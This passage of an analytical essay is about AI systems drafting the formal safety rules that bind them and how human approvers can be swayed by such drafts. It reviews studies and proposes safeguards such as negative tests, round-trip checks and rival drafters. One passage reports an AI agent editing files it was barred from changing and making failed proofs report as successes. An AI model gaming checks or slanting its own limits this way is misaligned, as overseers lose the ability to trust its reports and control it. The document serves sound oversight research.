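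The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited replies 160. A difference in length is expected when people start from a long text, but the edited replies also resembled the drafts in content, and differed significantly from the doctors' own replies. The drafts were less likely than the doctors' own replies to tell a patient to come in or to say what the doctor would do next, and more likely to offer general education and advice on self-care.

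Agreement between doctors also rose, from 0.10 for their own replies to 0.52 for the edited ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Chen and colleagues see a benefit in this consistency, but also a sign that the doctors may have adopted the model's assessment instead of using the draft to express their own. This fits the idea of scope framing quite well, because these doctors knew when to call a patient in, and their own replies included that advice more often than the drafts did.

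This influence could be harmful when a draft is wrong. The doctors judged that 7.1 per cent of the drafts they assessed could cause severe harm, and in one case death, if sent unedited. Most of these drafts misjudged how urgent the situation was. The doctors also said the drafts made them more efficient in 77 per cent of cases. The study didn't test whether a warning would have changed how they edited.

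In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro and colleagues, 2025), 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI drafts in a simulation. Four of the drafts contained planted errors. On average, the doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors, and they sent more than a third of the faulty drafts without any edits. They were checking plain English about their own subject, which should be easier than checking temporal logic.

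Doctors in real clinics rely on the drafts much less. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used only 19.4 per cent of the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* likewise reports that use was low in live trials and that nearly every draft needed edits. According to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), errors and unnecessary details in drafts can add to doctors' editing work.

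But people can ignore most drafts and still rely heavily on the rest. In the hospital described in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians used the draft as a template in 58 per cent of cases. Those who kept more than a tenth of a draft kept about 86 per cent of its text. Clinicians may mostly decide at a glance whether a draft is good enough, and change little if it is.

A doctor who dislikes a draft can also write her own reply in a minute or two. An approver who doesn't know temporal logic can't write her own specification, so she may accept one she would have rejected if she could easily replace it.

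### Writers with an opinionated assistant

The clinical drafts had gaps and errors, but nobody had designed them to favour a side. Research on writing assistants is closer to a conflict of interest, because those assistants were deliberately slanted.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people online to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote without help. Others used an assistant that suggested text as they wrote, which the researchers had set to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. A separate group of 500 people then judged the opinions in the posts.

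The posts leaned towards the assistant's side, and so did the writers' own views in a later survey, so accepting convenient sentences doesn't fully explain the effect.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues later ran two experiments on other social issues, with 2,582 participants in total. Again, attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants didn't notice that its suggestions were biased. The suggestions had more influence than similar arguments that participants only read, perhaps because people became more committed to views they had helped to write.

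The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift in attitudes. This is discouraging for a company that hopes to manage a conflict of interest by disclosing it. A notice that "the agent drafted its own limits" would be honest and easy to add, but it might not make the approver's judgement any more independent.

These results concern a framing effect, in which the way a draft presents a matter, rather than the draft's correctness, changes a reviewer's judgement. Similarly, the drafter of a payments rule could describe a looser limit as "reducing delays for genuine suppliers" or as "allowing larger payments without approval". Both descriptions may be true, but they draw attention to different consequences. If the approver then edits the text, she may feel that the rule is partly her own work, as the writers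 may have felt about their posts.

### How far the results carry to experts

An expert who approves safety specifications should have advantages over most of these participants. She knows the field, may have days instead of minutes, and is accountable if something goes wrong. She can also run tests, which the students and game players mostly could not. The writers had no right answer to defend, since reasonable people disagree about social media, so their attitudes may have been easier to change than a professional's view on whether a payment needs approval.

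Her job is also harder because a real specification may contain hundreds of rules that affect one another, and she must judge the world model it depends on as well. She gets little feedback, because a fault in a rule may not show for years, whereas a doctor sometimes learns within days that a reply was wrong. The clinical studies suggest that expertise doesn't prevent people from following a draft, and the logic studies suggest that expertise improves their reading only somewhat.

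The evidence therefore best supports the modest conclusion that a person's approval is a weaker sign of a specification's quality than most people would assume. How much weaker is uncertain, since the scores come from small games and simulated messages. The competence shadow could be larger or smaller than in Siddique's example. To measure it, he proposes having safety engineers analyse hazards under each way of working while researchers record how the engineers divide their effort and which of their own findings they keep.

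None of these experiments asked experts to approve formal rules that an AI system had drafted for itself. They don't show whether approvers miss more faults when the faults favour the drafter, or whether they read more carefully when they know the drafter will be bound by the result. They also didn't test the suggestion that auditors and investigators would make better reviewers. For the payments rule, the best reviewer might be someone who has spent years catching fake suppliers but has never seen a temporal formula, working with someone who can explain exactly what each formula allows.

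## Which arrangements keep the gain and reduce the conflict?

A clerk who can't read temporal logic can still describe a payment that should never go through. Several safeguards therefore ask people about specific cases instead of a formula. An AI system can still write the formula, so the company keeps most of the saved effort. The cases expose a rule that is too loose, whether the drafter slanted it or made a mistake.

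### Testing the draft

A negative test gives the draft a case the company knows is wrong and checks that the draft rejects it. Four such cases would expose all four loose versions of the payments rule discussed earlier. In each case the supplier is new and nobody has approved the payments.

| Forbidden case | Loose drafts that would allow it |
|---|---|
| Ten transfers of £499 to one account in an afternoon | The limit on each payment |
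| £500 at 23:59 and £500 at 00:01 to one account | The limit on each payment; the limit per calendar day |
| £500 at noon to each of two accounts with the same owner | The limit on each payment; the limit per account |
| £600 through the refund tool | The limit on transfers only |

Someone who knows how payment fraud works could write these tests in a few minutes, and a computer could rerun them after every revision. But they catch only the gaps that someone thought of.

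Tests of this kind have worked well on small programs. Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, collected 110 Dafny programs, each with an English description and test cases. Language models wrote the preconditions, postconditions and hints the verifier needs. For 106 of the programs, the models' preconditions and postconditions were logically equivalent to those experts had written.

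The tests in this study check the specification rather than the program's code. The verifier has to prove each expected result from the precondition and postcondition alone. One program looks for a number in a list and returns its position, or −1 if it's absent. A draft specification by Claude Opus 4.5 didn't rule out results below −1. The program never returns such a result, so it satisfied the draft and would have passed verification without the tests. But the draft allowed a search for 2 in the list 3, 2, 1, 3 to return either 1 or −5, so the verifier couldn't prove that the answer is 1, and the test failed.

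Faria and colleagues examined 165 of this model's failed attempts, excluding grammatical errors and timeouts. In seven, the program had passed the verifier and only the tests revealed a weak or missing postcondition. That is a small share, but a company that relied on the verifier alone would have accepted all seven.

The study also used negative tests, which are statements that the verifier should fail to prove. In the list above, 3 appears twice, so a search for it may return position 0 or position 3. If the verifier can prove that the answer is 0, the draft requires a more specific answer than the description does. Other negative tests supply a forbidden input, such as an unsorted list where the program needs a sorted one, and check that the precondition excludes it. With these tests, Claude corrected all four drafts that had differed from the experts' versions. One was too strict about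 the answer, and three accepted inputs that the description excluded. All four required more of the program than the description did, so none would have let a bad program pass.

This is a good result at a low price. Running two models together cost about eight cents per attempt, and most programs needed only a few attempts. But the programs were small and clearly described. The researchers also supplied the tests, and the models could see the ordinary ones while drafting.

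A company can also generate negative tests automatically by altering correct results. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a measure of how many altered results a specification rejects. The paper's example is a specification for finding the elements that two lists share. It requires every element of the result to appear in both lists, and forbids repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. The corrected version also requires every shared element to appear in the result.

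Lahiri cautions that the alterations should resemble mistakes that people and AI systems actually make. For the payments rule, doubling the amounts in a log of genuine payments could reveal that a draft has £5,000 instead of £500, but no change to the amounts would show that the draft leaves out the refund tool.

### Translating the formula back

Round-trip checking doesn't need anybody to supply cases. A model translates a rule into a formula, the formula back into English, and that English into a second formula. A solver, a program that settles logical questions, then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent.

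In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) tried this on 227 rules from Texas's traffic and wildlife laws, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. At first, between 45 and 67 per cent of the rules passed, depending on the model and the body of law. When a rule failed, the model looked for the step at which the meaning had changed and repaired the translation from there. These repairs raised the pass rate to between 79 and 86 per cent.

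Passing the round trip is a useful but fairly weak sign of a good translation. Amrollahi and colleagues had a separate, smaller language model compare each original rule with its English back-translation, an imperfect measure of whether the meaning had drifted. After repair, rules that failed the round trip were 1.4 to 2.5 times as likely to have drifted as those that passed, but about 16 per cent of the passing rules had drifted too.

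One of the researchers also judged 25 formulas without knowing which had passed, and considered 13 of the 14 passing formulas and 8 of the 11 failing ones faithful. The other four were mostly right, with one detail wrong. In a sample this small, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in the expected direction about one time in five.

The method's main weakness is that the solver compares the two formulas only with each other, not with the original sentence. Suppose a model turns "in any 24 hours" into a limit per calendar day. If it then accurately translates this formula into English as "on any calendar day", and that English into a second formula, the two formulas will match and the rule will pass. Accurate later translations can't reveal an error in the first, so somebody also has to compare the two English sentences.

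Using the same model throughout can also hide ambiguities. Suppose the model interprets a rule as a calendar-day limit, and the back-translation is "no more than £500 a day". When the model formalizes that sentence, it will probably interpret "a day" the same way. An unrelated model might interpret it as any 24 hours and write a different formula, and the check would then fail, as it should. If the original model also compares the English sentences, it may not detect a difference. Using an unrelated model reduces this risk, although even unrelated models make many of the same mistakes.

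Amrollahi and colleagues found a benefit from mixing models. GPT-5.2 identified the first translation as the faulty step in 83 per cent of the traffic repairs and 97 per cent of the wildlife repairs. When they had Claude find the faulty step and GPT-5.2 do everything else, the pass rate rose from 83 to 91 per cent for traffic and from 79 to 95 per cent for wildlife. The pass rate measures agreement between formulas, though, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean the formulas are more faithful.

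The researchers warn against using any of this output in safety-critical applications without independent review by a qualified formal methods expert, even if it has passed the check. For a company with hundreds of drafted rules, the round trip is therefore most useful for deciding which rules the expert should read first.

### Showing the approver what a rule allows

A fluent English explanation is poor evidence that a model has understood a rule, though an approver may prefer it to a formula. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026) tested model-written explanations of 587 AWS policies, which control who can reach which files and services. A model explained each policy in English and then, in a fresh session, rebuilt the policy from its own explanation.

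The models designed to reason before answering gave explanations of the original and rebuilt policies that were more than 90 per cent similar by an automatic measure. But depending on the model, 36 to 94 per cent of the rebuilt policies were equivalent to the originals. The same models correctly predicted whether a policy would allow a particular request only 59 to 68 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent.

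Vatsa and colleagues therefore built PolicySummarizer, a tool that derives a policy's meaning by logic and uses a language model only to make the result readable. The tool turns the policy into an automaton that accepts exactly the requests the policy allows, and derives an exact description from it. For one short policy about sharing songs and lyrics, this description ran to more than 4,000 characters, which the language model reduced to one line. The tool then compares the two descriptions by counting the requests they cover, up to a set length:

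$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

A is the set of requests in the exact description, and B is the set in the short one. J is the number of requests in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If J falls below a threshold the user has chosen, the tool shows the exact description instead of the short one.

A threshold below 1 would let a biased model leave out some permitted requests. At 0.95, a summary could omit 5 of 100, and those might be the 5 that the approver most needed to see. Vatsa and colleagues recommend a threshold of 1 for important reviews.

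They also tested the tool on 41 software engineers and graduate students, who reviewed policies first as raw code and then with the tool.

| Task | Correct with raw code | Correct with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| List everything that a policy allows | 61.0% | 100% |
| Give an example of access outside the intended area | 70.7% | 85.4% |
| Say what a revised policy newly allows | 43.9% | 95.1% |
| Say what a revised policy no longer allows | 39.0% | 92.7% |

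Participants did the same tasks twice, so practice probably explains some of the improvement. Vatsa and colleagues estimate that practice alone could have raised the lowest score to about 70 per cent, still far below 93 per cent.

A bigger limitation is that in both revision tasks the original and revised policies looked different but allowed exactly the same requests, so the right answer was "nothing". The rise from 39 to 93 per cent therefore shows that the tool prevents false alarms, but not that it helps people notice a loosened rule. Listing everything a policy allows is closer to an approver's problem. The policy in that task contained one very broad permission among several narrow ones, and every participant with the tool described the full extent of the broad one.

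AWS's analysis can already label a revision "more permissive", and a summary like PolicySummarizer's would also show exactly which requests the revision lets through. But PolicySummarizer describes single requests, so it couldn't show the effect of a total that builds up over 24 hours.

### Asking about one case

A concrete case can include the history that a rolling total depends on. For the payments rule, the approver could read this:

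*The company added a supplier last week. At 23:59 the agent pays it £500, and at 00:01 it pays the same account another £500. Nobody approved either payment. Should the agent have stopped the second one?*

Answering the question requires no knowledge of formal logic. "Yes" rules out the limit per calendar day, and "no" rules out the limit over any 24 hours. "I don't know" is also useful because it shows that the company hasn't decided what its rule means. Someone with the authority can then decide, instead of leaving the choice to the drafter.

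Lahiri describes a tool called TiCoder that works this way for program code. It generates several candidate programs from one request and searches for inputs on which they disagree. The user then marks a possible result as right, wrong or undefined. For example, if the request is to find the shared elements of two lists, the user might accept [2, 3] for [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], but reject [2, 2] for [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3]. The tool can then discard every program that keeps repeated elements.

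The user study in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) measured how accurately Python developers judged AI-generated code, how long they took and how much mental effort they needed. According to Lahiri, the 15 professional developers judged the code correctly 84 per cent of the time with TiCoder and 40 per cent without it, and found the work less demanding with it. The effect is large, but the study was small. The developers were judging code for benchmark problems, so the figures may not carry over to safety rules.

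A few well-chosen cases can settle which reading of a rule is intended. Suppose the payments rule leaves four points open: whether the window rolls or restarts at midnight, whether the limit applies to accounts or their owners, whether approved payments count, and whether refunds count. If the points are independent, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible readings, and four yes-or-no answers identify the intended one. Each case should test only one point. If the payments on either side of midnight also went to different accounts, a "no" could be about either the window or the accounts.

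The company can keep the answers as tests for later revisions. A series of small exemptions would then be less likely to change the rule unnoticed.

Like any comparison of versions, though, this method would produce no question about refunds if every candidate left them out.

### Listing dangers before reading a draft

To catch an omission like this, somebody has to think about refunds before reading a draft that directs attention elsewhere. The company could ask a fraud investigator, a payments clerk and the engineer who runs the agent to list the ways money might reach the wrong person and write at least one forbidden case for each. The engineer would also list every tool that can move money, using the agent's actual configuration instead of the drafter's description of it.

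The support for this order comes from reasoning and from Siddique's illustrative model, in which going first helped people only if they had enough time. Listing the forbidden cases might take the three of them half a day. The company would need much of this work anyway, since the cases can later serve as negative tests. AI systems could then suggest additions to the list, with less risk of narrowing what people think about.

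### Comparing two drafts

The company could next give the rule and the list of dangers to two drafters from different developers, without letting either see the other's work. A solver would look for cases that one draft allows and the other forbids, and the approver would receive those cases as questions. Computing is cheap, so the main constraint would be the approver's time.

*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) shows how much comparing specifications can reveal. The paper audits CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 programming problems in Lean, each with an English description and a human-written reference specification. AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 wrote their own specifications and tried to prove them equivalent to the references. An agent that concluded no proof was possible had to explain why.

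The audit found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, and CLEVER accepted all 80 findings. Many were slips in notation, such as writing "and" where the specification needed "if". The same slip in the payments rule would produce "the payee is new and the total is at most £500", which would make every payment to an established supplier a violation.

Proving programs correct revealed far fewer of these errors. When Claude tried to prove programs correct against the references, it reported a faulty specification in 44 of the 81 problems the audit had found faulty, but it completed the proof in 34 others. It completed the proof in 13 of the 17 problems where the fault probably weakened the specification, and in only 21 of the other 64. Comparing specifications is therefore especially useful for finding weak ones, which proof attempts are least likely to expose.

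Two specifications can also agree because they contain the same mistake. On one problem, GPT-5.4 reproduced an error in the reference specification. Because the two matched, the error went unnoticed until a later run that included test cases. On another problem, both specifications relied on the same faulty definition. If a company gave both drafters a bad definition of "payee", their drafts could match and still be wrong.

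A more technical gap comes from the way CLEVER defines equivalence. Let f be a program, x an input, and P and Q two specifications:

$$\forall f:\quad \big(\forall x\; P(f,x)\big)\;\Leftrightarrow\;\big(\forall x\; Q(f,x)\big)$$

Here, two specifications count as equivalent if exactly the same programs satisfy both. Two specifications that no program can satisfy are therefore equivalent, whatever else they contain. Suppose two draft specifications for a payments agent both mistakenly require it to answer each request before it arrives. No agent can do this, so the drafts count as equivalent even if one sets the limit at £500 and the other at £5,000. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing specifications case by case, or showing first that at least one program satisfies each.

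Thirteen more problems had descriptions that could reasonably be read in several ways, and the agents' specifications followed different readings from the reference specifications. This is a defect in a benchmark because a good answer gets no credit, but it is useful to a company because the approver can choose between the readings herself.

Asking one drafter for several versions is a partial substitute for using several drafters. Sosso and colleagues had Claude write up to four readings of each problem where its guided run hadn't matched the reference. Of the 24 such problems with a sound reference, the extra readings produced a match in 9. The other 15 suggest that a single drafter can have trouble finding readings other than its own.

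Comparison also produces false alarms. GPT-5.4 flagged reference errors in 8 of the 80 problems that had passed the audit. Models from different developers also share many mistakes, so an approver should still test the parts where two drafts agree.

### Who picks the test cases?

The value of a test depends heavily on who chose it. Suppose a draft wrongly allows 5 per cent of the harmful cases that matter to the company. If somebody independent picks n harmful cases at random, the chance that at least one exposes the fault is:

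$$1-(1-0.05)^n$$

This gives about 64 per cent for 20 cases and 95 per cent for 59. The calculation fails if the drafter picks the cases. A drafter that has written a limit per calendar day could supply a thousand payments made at noon, and the draft would handle every one correctly. This could happen without deception, because a model that reads "any 24 hours" as a calendar day has little reason to test payments around midnight. The conflict of interest would then return, and the long list of passed tests might make the approver more confident.

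An AI agent may also alter the test. In Sosso and colleagues' early runs, the agent built on Kimi K2.5 often edited parts of the file it wasn't allowed to change. It sometimes added an assumption to the theorem it had to prove, and some of its edits caused failed attempts to be reported as successes. The researchers had to make their software restore the original text. Faria and colleagues also added safeguards to stop models from inserting unproved assumptions or deleting test conditions.

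For these reasons, the company should keep several steps out of the drafter's hands:

- listing the dangers and forbidden cases, and deciding the right answer to each case
- choosing the tests, including some that the drafter never sees
- supplying the facts that the rule depends on, such as the list of tools and the definition of a payee
- running the tests and comparisons on files that the drafter can't edit
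- describing the results to the approver

The drafter can still suggest new dangers and tests, as long as it can't remove or change existing ones. An unrelated model could do much of the other work, including searching for cases where two drafts differ. But people should decide which answers are right. Lahiri argues that only the user can ultimately say whether a specification is correct, because the intention it should express exists only in the user's head.

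A company that can't afford every safeguard should probably start with the forbidden cases and the questions about concrete payments, because both cost little and draw on what its staff already know. A sensible next step is to add a second drafter and have a formal-methods expert concentrate on the rules where the drafts differ or a test fails.

The table's ratings are judgements based on this evidence. They assume that the drafter controls none of the safeguards.

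| Safeguard | Weak rule | Vacuous rule | Danger left out | Slanted explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative tests | Catches it if a test covers the gap | Usually catches it | Catches it only if somebody listed the danger | Unaffected by it | Faria and colleagues: 110 small programs |
| Round-trip check | Catches some unclear or unstable translations | May miss it | Misses it | Little help | Amrollahi and colleagues: 227 legal rules |
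| Exact summary of what a rule allows | Helps the approver see it | Makes it obvious | Helps only with actions that the policy covers | Strong protection at a threshold of 1 | Vatsa and colleagues: 41 people |
| Questions about concrete cases | Catches it where candidate drafts differ | Catches it if another candidate isn't vacuous | Misses it if every candidate does | Good protection if the questions are neutral | Lahiri: 15 developers judging code |
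| List of dangers written before the draft | Supplies tests for it | Supplies tests for it | Best protection | Some protection | Reasoning and an illustrative model |
| Comparison of two unrelated drafts | Catches it unless both drafts share the fault | Catches it unless both drafts are vacuous | Catches it if one drafter thinks of the danger | Some protection | Sosso and colleagues: 161 problems |
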